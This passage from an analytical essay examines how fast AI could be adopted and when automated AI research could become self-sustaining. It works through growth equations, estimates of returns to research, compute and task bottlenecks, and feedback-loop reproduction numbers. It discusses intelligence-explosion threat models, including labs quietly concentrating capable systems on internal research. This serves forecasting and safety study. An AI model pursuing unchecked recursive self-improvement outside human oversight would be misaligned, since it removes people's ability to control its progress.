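The estimate also depends on having tens of billions of digital workers. If 200 million agents were running in two years and capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would take about three more years to reach 20 billion. Firms would then have to find work for all of them.

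### Why adoption may take decades

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that capable models raise output only after companies have developed useful products, workers have learned to use them, firms have reorganised, and laws and norms have adapted. They expect this process to be slow. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread. Even during the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3 percent a year, but it transformed the world because it continued for so long.

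Software shows how a fast technology can have slow effects. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If the estimate is right, free and instant code would raise an engineer's output by at most half.

Kapoor and Narayanan also expect workers to shift to tasks that AI can't yet do as it makes other tasks cheap, so the work people do will keep changing. Workers have shifted this way during past automation, but doing so again depends on their moving faster than AI improves. Someone who spends two years training for a job is no better off if AI learns to do it in one year.

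They also distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (what people allow it to do). An AI might be able to plan medical research as well as any scientist, but it couldn't do the scientist's job unless society let it run large experiments on people. They expect firms to supervise AI because mistakes are expensive, and they want regulation to strengthen that incentive where necessary.

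This argument is convincing for medicine and law, where regulators can refuse permission, but less so for work that nobody licenses. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra grants that replacing every last job will take a long time, because the most cautious adopters determine the date. She is more concerned with where the first explosive consequences might occur, and cautious adopters have no influence on that.

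Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they may be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, and that it could bring "some discontinuities in impact" even if wider adoption is slower. They add that the usual definitions of AGI don't capture this, since AGI might arrive long before or after recursive self-improvement. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan keeps the exception but still denies that anything a company achieves in a laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work. On recursive self-improvement, the two are closer to their opponents than their title suggests, because they too treat automated research as the threshold most likely to matter.

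### What firms report so far

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. It broadened the question in November 2025, so figures from before and after that date are not comparable. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) gives the earlier figures, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the later ones.

| Date | Use the question covers | Share of US firms |
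|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Late 2025 | Producing goods or services | about 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| Early October 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |

If the share kept rising by the same number of percentage points a year, it would reach 90 percent in about eight years, or in six or seven if it followed the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies. That is faster than electricity spread, but the share includes even limited use of AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 percent of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. Large firms are well ahead. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, puts use at 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250 employees and 21 to 24 percent among those with fewer than 50.

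Firms have recently predicted their own adoption of AI fairly accurately. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it by the second quarter of 2026, according to a government study that TechInformed describes. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows similar expectations over the following months, with 20 to 23 percent of firms planning to use AI. A sudden rise in these plans might be an early sign that AI can act as a drop-in worker.

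Firms report very small effects. Tabarrok notes that between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7 percent said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In their sample 69 percent of firms used AI, far more than in the Census data, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week and expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or about half a percent a year.

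Kapoor and Narayanan would predict these figures, but Aschenbrenner would predict much the same, because he argues that firms will get little from AI until integration becomes easy. The surveys would distinguish between the two views only after a system arrived that needed almost no integration.

Consumer use hints at what might happen then, since anyone can open a chatbot without reorganising anything. OpenAI's *AI at Work* (2025) reports that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week less than three years after its launch. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five employed Americans said AI now does work they used to give to a coworker or contractor. But easy access doesn't guarantee large gains, and OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* warns of a "conversion gap" between what AI can do and what people and firms get from it.

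### Deployment inside AI companies

AI companies can avoid most of these delays by using new models in their own research. Chan and colleagues note that a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware takes years because it depends on factories and construction.

OpenAI's experience shows how quickly a company can adopt AI agents. *How agents are transforming work*, published by OpenAI, reports that until August 2025 the company's average employee spent less than 10 percent of their tokens on Codex, its agent for coding and other work. Within about a year, Codex had become the main AI tool in every department, including legal and recruiting. Tokens are a poor measure of how much work AI does, and OpenAI is unusual in employing the people who built the tool. Still, OpenAI had to change its habits as any other company would, and the change took months.

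Cotra worries that AI companies will concentrate on this internal use. They might sell just enough to keep investors interested and put most of their effort into AI research, since a good personal assistant would be much easier to build afterwards. The public would then see modest products until a far more capable system appeared. Narayanan thinks this is unlikely, because he expects AI to learn much of what it needs from real customers. But he told Cotra that he would substantially change his views if he saw AI systems inside these companies acting as team leaders, handling purchases and moving significant amounts of money.

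Outside AI companies, delays in adoption would remain even if AI research sped up greatly. Narayanan's example is medicine, where clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. AI systems might design a good cancer drug in a week, but doctors would still have to wait for the trial results.

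## When AI research by AI becomes self-sustaining

An AI company can immediately use each new model to improve its software. Better software then does more research, which produces still better software. But research also tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas, so this loop might speed up, hold steady or fade. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call it a *self-sustaining acceleration* if AI progress keeps speeding up while human labour and computing hardware stay fixed. They show that an intelligence explosion might not happen even if AI does all the research, although I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

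### The growth equation

Economists usually start from an equation that Chad Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in a whole economy. Applied to AI software, it is

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

The left-hand side is the speed at which software improves. The symbols on the right have these meanings:

- *A* is software efficiency. If a new method needs half as much computing power to produce an equally good model, *A* doubles. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, *A* rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.
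- *R* is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- *λ* (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If it is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work.
- *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.8, then after each doubling of efficiency the same researchers produce percentage gains 1.74 times more slowly.
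- *δ* (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth fades whenever *β* is above zero. If *β* is 0.8 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the second takes 1.74 years and the fifth takes about nine. Cunningham and colleagues note that studies of AI software and of industries from farming to semiconductors find this pattern.

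Growth can stay steady if the number of researchers keeps rising. Efficiency then grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as research effort. This ratio is the *returns to research effort*, or *r*. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling of effort brings one and a half doublings of efficiency. Effort here can mean either this year's total or the total since the field began, because under steady growth the two rise at the same rate.

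### When AI does all the research

Suppose AI replaces every researcher and the company buys no more computers. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to *C* × *A*, where *C* is computing power. Computers that could run 10,000 AI researchers can run 20,000 once the software needs half as much computation. Putting *CA* in place of *R* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

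Each doubling of efficiency now doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the pace by 2^*λ*. It also makes ideas harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^*β*. Growth therefore speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if *r* is above 1. If *r* is 1, the two effects cancel and the growth rate stays constant.

The table shows how much depends on *r*. It assumes that *λ* is 0.8 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year in every case.

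| *β* | *r* | Time for the fifth doubling, with a fixed number of people | Time for the fifth doubling, with AI researchers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 3 years | 4 months |
| 0.8 | 1 | 9 years | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 0.67 | 28 years | 3 years |

Growth fades in the bottom row, but far more slowly than it would with people alone. Full automation would be valuable to a company even if it did not set off an acceleration.

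Ord uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + *λ* − *β*. His *r* exceeds 1 in the same cases, but its value is usually different, so figures from different papers are not interchangeable.

The equation includes the number of AI researchers the computers can run, but not how good those researchers are, so Ord describes it as a labour explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent when that was more productive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* criticises most existing models for merging progress in efficiency with progress in capability. It describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which research is like picking apples and AI can reach only up to a certain height. Adding pickers clears the low branches sooner, but picking the higher apples still requires a longer reach.

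Chan and colleagues point out that the step from *A* to the number of researchers is exact only if *A* measures how little computing power a finished model needs to run. The available estimates instead measure how little computing power developers need to train a model of given ability. Using them requires assuming that a model trained with twice the effective computing power is worth twice as many researchers.

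### When AI does part of the research

Real laboratories use a mixture of people and AI. A common way to combine them is

*R* = *H*^(1 − *s*) × (*CA*)^*s*

where *H* is human labour and *s* is AI's share of research effort. If *s* is 50 percent, doubling the number of AI researchers raises total effort by 41 percent. Efficiency now feeds back into research only to the power *s*, so the condition for acceleration becomes

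*s* × *r* > 1

If *r* is 1.5, the switch comes when AI supplies two-thirds of research effort, and if *r* is 1.2, when it supplies 83 percent. If *r* is below 1, the switch never comes, because AI would have to supply more than 100 percent of the effort.

In principle, a laboratory could estimate *s* from its accounts. If it spends its money well, AI's share of research effort equals the share of the laboratory's spending on research labour that goes to running AI. Cunningham and colleagues found no published figures on how much laboratories spend on running AI for research.

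Progress accelerates only slightly just past the switch, so an observer might need several doublings of efficiency to notice the change. Suppose *λ* is 0.9 and *β* is 0.6, so that *r* is 1.5. When AI's share is 70 percent, just past the switch, each doubling takes only 2 percent less time than the one before. At 100 percent, each takes 19 percent less.

As with the uranium pile, though, there could be signs beforehand. The next table shows how fast software efficiency would eventually grow if the number of human researchers rose 10 percent a year and hardware stayed fixed.

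| AI's share of research effort | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% a year | 12% a year | 15% a year |
| 50% | 7% | 15% | 30% |
| 60% | 6% | 17% | 60% |
| 80% | 4% | 60% | keeps accelerating |
| 90% | 3% | keeps accelerating | keeps accelerating |

When *r* is above 1, growth rises as the switch gets closer. When *r* is 0.8, long-run growth falls as AI's share rises, because the research depends less on people, whose number is growing, and more on computers, whose number is not. In practice, companies buy more computers. With full automation, an *r* of 0.8 and hardware growing 10 percent a year, software efficiency would grow 40 percent a year. This growth would stop if the hardware stopped growing, so it isn't self-sustaining, but it is five times the growth in the table's top row.

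The table also holds AI's share fixed, but better AI can take over new tasks. Suppose there is 1,000 times as much AI labour as human labour, and a doubling of efficiency raises AI's share from 50 to 52 percent. Research effort then rises by 65 percent instead of 41 percent, as if AI's share were already 72 percent. If *r* is 1.5, that is enough for growth to accelerate well before AI supplies two-thirds of the effort. The extra boost lasts only while there are tasks left to take over, so if *r* is below 1, the boost can produce only a temporary acceleration.

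### Why bottlenecks move the switch

The formula for mixed research unrealistically keeps AI's share of effort fixed however many AI researchers there are, which implies that a company could always make up for a shortage of people with more AI. If some research tasks need people, AI's effective share shrinks as AI labour becomes abundant. For example, a million AI programmers would add little while they waited for three people to decide which experiments to run.

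The weak-link model of the economy can show how far this moves the point at which growth starts to accelerate. If the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.5, which makes them fairly poor substitutes, and *r* is 1.5, growth still starts to accelerate when a 1 percent rise in AI labour raises research effort by two-thirds of a percent. The share of tasks AI must do to reach that point depends on how much AI labour there is.

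| AI labour relative to human labour | Share of research tasks AI must do |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 82% |
| 100 times | 93% |
| 1,000 times | 97.8% |
| 10,000 times | 99.3% |

The answer would be 67 percent in every row if there were no bottlenecks. Because of bottlenecks, a laboratory could pass the switch and then fall back below it if its AI workforce grew faster than the list of tasks AI could do. To stay past the switch while AI labour grows tenfold, the laboratory would have to cut the human share of tasks by about two-thirds.

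If research tasks can't substitute for each other at all, and AI labour is plentiful, extra AI adds nothing until AI can do every task. AI research then becomes self-sustaining at the research-automation threshold. Bottlenecks like these delay an intelligence explosion, and people usually raise them as an objection to one. They also strengthen the case that human performance is a special point, because the feedback loop in AI research stays weak until AI can match people at the last few research tasks and then becomes much stronger.

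### Before human level, at it, beyond it or nowhere

Under the conditions above, the feedback threshold could fall almost anywhere above or below human level, even if AI capability improves at a steady pace.

If bottlenecks are weak and *r* is high, acceleration could begin while people still do much of the research. The AI might be excellent at writing code and running experiments but poor at choosing what to study. Human level would then be the wrong threshold to watch, and anyone waiting for AI to match researchers at everything would notice the acceleration late.

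If bottlenecks are strong and *r* is above 1, the threshold falls at or very near human level. Human level here means matching good AI researchers at every task the research needs, on the hardware available. The claim that human level is special is strongest in this case. The AI doesn't have to match people at tasks outside AI research, such as cooking or nursing.

The threshold could also lie beyond human level. Suppose copies of an ordinary researcher run into diminishing returns, with an *r* of 0.8. Chan and colleagues suggest that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If so, using a doubling of efficiency to make AI smarter might help research more than using it to run twice as many copies. The gain in intelligence would have to multiply effective research effort by at least 2.4 to make up for an *r* of 0.8. That might happen only after AI had passed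 the best human researchers.

There may be no threshold if *r* is below 1 and greater intelligence doesn't compensate. Chan and colleagues note that even if *r* starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1, because software can't improve forever on a physical computer. But the claim only requires *r* to stay above 1 long enough for AI to improve a great deal.

### Estimates of the returns to research

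The most widely cited estimates come from Epoch AI. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) compared the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured effort by counting published papers, and efficiency by how much less computing power a program needs each year to do equally well.

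Chan and colleagues report central estimates of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 percent credible interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, which, taken at face value, puts the switch between 31 and 94 percent of research effort. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend well below 1, so automated research in those fields could fade.

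The separate values behind these ratios look odd. Averaged across the three fields, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01. A *λ* above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, with no net loss from researchers getting in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that this is unrealistic and that the data aren't sufficient to determine the two values separately, but they hope the ratio is more reliable.

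Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't depend on counting papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They estimate that two-thirds of its research spending went on computing, which implies that total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency improved about threefold a year over the same period. These figures give an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

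Cunningham and colleagues get almost the same answer by assuming that effort and efficiency both tripled each year, which makes *r* equal to 1. They also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting all kinds of software progress. If research effort still tripled, *r* would be 2.1. Effort may also have grown faster, which would make *r* lower. The estimate of *r* therefore depends heavily on the growth rate of efficiency, which is uncertain.

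Several known biases push in different directions:

- **Borrowed ideas.** Language models use ideas from other fields and from universities. Ho and Whitfill think university research has probably grown more slowly than research in companies. Including it would lower the growth of effort and raise *r*.
- **Growing computers.** Some methods, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help much more at large scale. If past software gains depended on ever-larger training runs, Chan and colleagues warn, *r* would be lower on fixed hardware.
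- **Missing improvements.** Most estimates cover only the initial training of a model. They leave out later training and better tools for using the model, which would raise *r*.
- **Steady progress.** Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software improvement, so they assumed it was constant. Reasoning models may have sped it up.

The equation is also untested for the rapid growth in research effort that automation could bring. It describes economies in which research effort and productivity grow a few percent a year, but automated research could multiply effort a thousandfold in a short time. Ho and Whitfill conclude that more statistical analysis of old data will not settle the matter. They propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measuring how much they discover.

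They also raise the most serious objection to their own estimates. If researchers need computing power for experiments and its supply is fixed, the effective value of *r* falls to about a third, which would put every estimate below 1 (see "How fast the acceleration could be once it starts"). Leaving that problem aside, the evidence leans slightly towards an *r* above 1, but most estimates are so close to 1 that an ordinary measurement error could change whether they fall above or below it.

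### A test that doesn't need the full equation

Nobody knows exactly how people, AI and experiments combine to produce discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to guess by working with elasticities. They treat the loop as a chain in which research makes software more efficient, efficiency makes models more capable, and capable models add to research effort. Multiplying the elasticities along the chain gives the strength of the loop:

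*r* × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency)

Growth accelerates if the product is above 1. When models improve only in efficiency, as in the equation for mixed research, the product of the last two terms is *s*, so the condition becomes *s* × *r* > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. If *r* is 1, a 4.5-point gain must also double research effort to keep growth from fading, which is roughly 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 raised its whole research output by 15 percent.

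That standard is demanding because it applies to research as a whole. A model that makes programmers 15 percent faster falls short of it if programming is only part of the work. But the threshold also depends on *r*. At 1.9, the central estimate for language models, it would be about 8 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figure for recent models is 9 percent, which they think is probably too high (see "How far AI research is automated now"). Whether the loop has already passed the threshold therefore depends partly on which estimate of *r* is right.

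The elasticities can also change as AI improves, so passing the test once doesn't guarantee a long acceleration. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Halving the computing power that process needs brings the total from 100 units to 75, and halving it again brings the total to 62.5. The total can never fall below 50, so efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call a short-lived acceleration like this a *growth spurt*. They think spurts are likely because AI will probably help most where it can check results easily, as in making existing code run faster. Some of that work is also close to a natural limit, since code that already gets half the theoretical maximum out of a chip can only become twice as fast.

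A rapid gain in efficiency could also have little effect outside the laboratory. AI might become much better at optimising software while its ability to run a business improved no faster than before, perhaps for lack of suitable training data.

### A reproduction number for research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a *reproduction number* for AI research, which works like the multiplication factor in a uranium pile:

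reproduction number = (potential gain × share that gets through) / increase in difficulty

The potential gain is how much an improvement in AI could raise later research productivity. The share that gets through is what remains of that gain after review, failed tests and other obstacles between a discovery and the next model. In the growth equation for mixed research, the reproduction number is *s* × *r*.

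Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 3 percent, but only 60 percent of that gain reaches the next model. If research also gets 2 percent harder, the reproduction number is 0.6 × 3 / 2, or 0.9, and the effect of each improvement shrinks from one generation to the next. If the company then speeds up its reviews so that 80 percent of the gain reaches the next model, the number rises to 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1 even though the current model is no better than before.

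So the number need not pass 1 at any particular level of capability. Burtsev adds that people can remain heavily involved, as long as they evaluate and use AI's contributions efficiently. A fully autonomous system whose results keep failing their tests could be further from the threshold than a well-run team of people and AI.

Fast progress is also poor evidence that the number is above 1. In Burtsev's basic model, more money or more human researchers speed up progress without changing the number, just as *δ* affects the pace in the growth equation but doesn't appear in the condition. A rich laboratory might advance quickly even though it is below the threshold, while a smaller one that is above it might only slowly begin to accelerate. Telling them apart would require measuring how much each generation of AI helps to build the next, and how much harder the research has become.

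The number can also fall back below 1. Burtsev considers a research approach that has a limit and becomes harder to advance as it nears that limit. Halfway there, further progress gets harder twice as fast as at the start. If the number began at 1.8 and the potential gain stayed the same, it would be down to 0.9 by that point. A new approach could raise the limit and start the process again. These examples illustrate what the model allows, and nobody has yet measured the number for a real laboratory.

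### Several loops at once

Laboratories learn from each other's publications, products and former staff. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 units at the other. Each laboratory is below the threshold on its own, but together they produce 1.1 units for every unit, so their combined progress accelerates. Burtsev proves that a research community can be self-amplifying in this way even when none of its members is, so assessing each company separately could miss the threshold.

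Progress in one technology can speed up progress in another. Better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Revenue from AI also pays for further improvements to both. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in each sector can make research in the others more productive. They find that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is strong enough by itself.

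In their simulation, AI does all software research but only 5 percent of tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. The economists based the simulation on recent trends in AI progress, but kept it simple and left out bottlenecks. The result is better evidence that a little automation in other sectors can greatly strengthen the feedback loop in software research than it is for any particular date.

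*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same four economists, describes what happens if AI automates every sector equally. Long-run growth doubles once AI does 8 percent of the tasks that people do now, and becomes explosive at 13 percent. Automating research on computer hardware counts for several times as much as automating ordinary production, because diminishing returns have historically been much weaker in hardware research.

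The 13 percent figure is low because each kind of growth in the model adds to the others. Replacing a modest share of workers eases the shortage of labour that limits investment in machines today, and extra research makes all the machines better.

Such a low threshold is hard to reconcile with history. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over nearly half of all tasks in American business between 1950 and 2023, but growth didn't explode. That mismatch probably arises partly because the 13 percent calculation leaves out weak links. Davidson and colleagues accept that weak links matter, but think fast enough automation could offset them, much as a rising AI share can strengthen the loop inside a laboratory. They also note that the effect might take many decades to become visible in an economy only just past the threshold.

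### Why most feedback loops stay small

AI Impacts objects that feedback loops are common but rarely dominate, and the reproduction number helps explain why. In Grace's example of Google's search engine, each gain led to a further gain only about half a percent as large. Better computer chips help engineers design the next chips, but engineers, factories and money contribute most of the rest. For nearly every technology, the product contributes only a small share of the work of improving it, and that share remains small over time.

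AI is unusual because its share can in principle rise to 100 percent. The many weak loops are therefore little evidence about a technology that can replace its own developers. They do show that self-improvement alone isn't enough, and that anyone predicting an acceleration should state AI's share and the value of *r*.

A similar feedback loop may have driven human population growth for a very long time. Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the human population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, better technology fed more people, and growth sped up. Figures for prehistoric populations are very rough, but the mechanism is the same as in fully automated research, with people in place of software. The loop broke down in the last two centuries, when families in richer countries began to have fewer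 children and extra wealth no longer produced extra researchers. AI could restore the link between wealth and the number of researchers, because a company that earns more or writes better software can run more AI researchers.

The AI Impacts objection applies more strongly to the size of *r*. Kremer's loop took hundreds of thousands of years, and the farming and tools people were improving had a lot of room to get better. Nobody knows how much AI software can still improve, or whether a larger workforce can find the remaining ideas.

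## How fast the acceleration could be once it starts

AI research can meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration and still speed up so slowly that no one notices for years. The growth equation omits much of what slows a real laboratory. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, some tasks may stay slow or need people, and an improvement can help with further research only after the company has built and tested a model that uses it.

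### Whether more researchers can make up for fixed computing power

Most ideas in AI research need an experiment, and most experiments involve training a model. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no more computers, the researchers would have to share the same machines. They might choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, or they might spend most of their time waiting for a machine.

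How much they could achieve depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what different values would mean for fully automated research on fixed hardware:

- **Above 1:** extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, and research accelerates if *r* is above 1, as before.
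- **Exactly 1:** *r* must first be multiplied by labour's share of research spending. If that share is a third, the estimate of 1.9 for language models falls to 0.63, and growth fades.
- **Below 1:** research effort has a ceiling. Growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

The initial jump could be large even when growth eventually fades. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models the pace of software progress as labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, which has an elasticity of 1. The table shows the effect of multiplying research labour by a thousand at different elasticities, with the same starting weights.

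| Elasticity of substitution | Pace of research with 1,000 times the labour and the same computing power |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 380 times as fast |
| 1 | 45 times |
| 0.89 | 22 times |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times |
| 0 | no change |

No laboratory has made such a large change, so these figures extrapolate the formula far beyond the evidence. But they show that a shortage of computing power could prevent an intelligence explosion and still allow a very abrupt speed-up.

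To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected data on staff, wages and computing prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. That response implies an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour and computing power good substitutes.

The result reverses if small tests don't show what works in a large model and researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest training runs. If a company's computing power for research and its largest training run both grow a hundredfold, it can run no more full-size experiments than before, and each one costs more relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu count full-size experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimate an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the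 estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. Better algorithms don't solve the problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same proportion.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu lacked yearly data on how the companies divided their computing power, so they assumed that each company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The higher estimate falls to 0.89 when they calculate computing prices differently. It also changes greatly when they account for the size of training runs, which shouldn't happen if raw computing power is the right measure. Cunningham and colleagues,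 who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Recent models provide some indirect evidence. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. If leading models don't need ever-larger training runs, full-size experiments need not keep getting more expensive, which weakens the case for the lower elasticity.

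But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic may have needed a huge number of experiments to find its better algorithms. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Some of that presumably went on serving customers. Anthropic's algorithms improved while its hardware was growing rapidly, so we can't tell from its record how fast they would improve on fixed hardware. The record does suggest that a shortage of computing power would be more likely to slow an acceleration than to stop it, since companies keep buying more.

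Growing hardware may also have inflated the measured gains from past algorithms. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Davidson thinks such methods only slightly weaken the case for an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. Training runs don't grow much in that time, so most of the measured gain would have occurred even if the runs had stayed the same size.

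### Tasks that stay slow or human

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research in any field as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. (He is not the Chad Jones behind the growth equation.) How much AI speeds up research depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the slow tasks hold back the rest.

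In his main example the bottlenecks are strong, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. If research consisted of two equally important tasks and one became infinitely fast, progress would only double. Machines already do half of all research tasks and receive a third of the budget. Making them infinitely productive at those tasks would make progress 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of the machine tasks, because the others depend on equipment such as microscopes, progress would be only 1.44 times as fast.

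The gains could be much larger if AI also takes over tasks from people. The next table applies Jones's formula to the same example, with a fixed research budget.

| Share of today's human tasks that AI takes over | Fastest possible pace | Gain in machine productivity needed for a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25 times | impossible |
| 25% | 4 times | impossible |
| 50% | 9 times | impossible |
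| 60% | 14 times | about 115 times |
| 80% | 56 times | about 11 times |
| 90% | 225 times | about 6 times |
| 100% | no limit | about 4 times |

A tenfold pace doesn't require full automation, but AI must take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, no matter how well it does them. After that, each time the share of tasks left to humans halves, the fastest possible pace quadruples. As with weak links in the wider economy, the largest gains come at the end, so how abrupt the change is depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining human tasks.

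Part of Jones's evidence for strong bottlenecks is an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The study compared teams made up of different people, so it is only a rough guide to what happens when machines improve. Jones also points out that a computer can run in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. He expects weaker bottlenecks in fields such as software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. AI research is closer to software design than to drug development, but it needs experiments, so it falls between the two.

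### How the length of a development cycle limits growth

An improved training method can't help with research until a company has used it to train a model, tested the model and put it to work. Ord shows that the time this takes, called the generation time, determines whether growth can approach a vertical asymptote, a date at which AI capability becomes infinite in the equations.

The usual growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so an *r* above 1 always leads to an asymptote. Ord instead models improvement in steps. If each trip around the loop takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so capability is still finite at the end of the year. An asymptote would require the time per trip to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite time.

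Ord illustrates this with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AI does all the research needed to double the speed of computers, and each doubling makes the AI researchers think twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, computer speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time.

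Growth without an asymptote can still be faster than exponential, so the lack of one is a poor reason to expect a gentle change. If some measure of AI capability grows by 10 percent in the first month, and the growth rate rises by 10 percentage points each month, the measure is about 310 times as high after a year. At a constant 10 percent a month, it would be only about three times as high. Ord considers growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote the most likely form of an explosive feedback loop.

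Ord doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take seconds, as when an AI rewrites the software tools around it, but they improve only a small part of the system and probably run out of gains quickly. Better training methods take months to produce gains, and new ways of making chips can take decades. In a scenario Ord finds plausible, progress speeds up as AI shortens the loop, settles into fast exponential growth once the loop can't get much shorter, and levels off as AI approaches some limit.

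According to Chan and colleagues, training a leading model can take three months or more. A company can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model after its initial training, or by finding ways to train with less computing power, but they say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

### Why the start could go unnoticed

Burtsev calculates how a delay limits growth when the reproduction number for AI research, *R*, is above 1. Suppose an AI becomes slightly better at research than it would otherwise have been. The advantage can grow at a rate of at most

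ln(*R*)/*τ*

where ln is the natural logarithm and *τ* (tau) is the time before an improvement returns as greater research ability. More researchers or computing power can't push growth past this limit unless they also shorten the cycle or raise *R*. At the limit, each cycle multiplies the advantage by *R*. If *R* is 1.5 and a cycle takes three months, the rate is 0.405/0.25, or 1.62 a year, and the advantage doubles in about five months.

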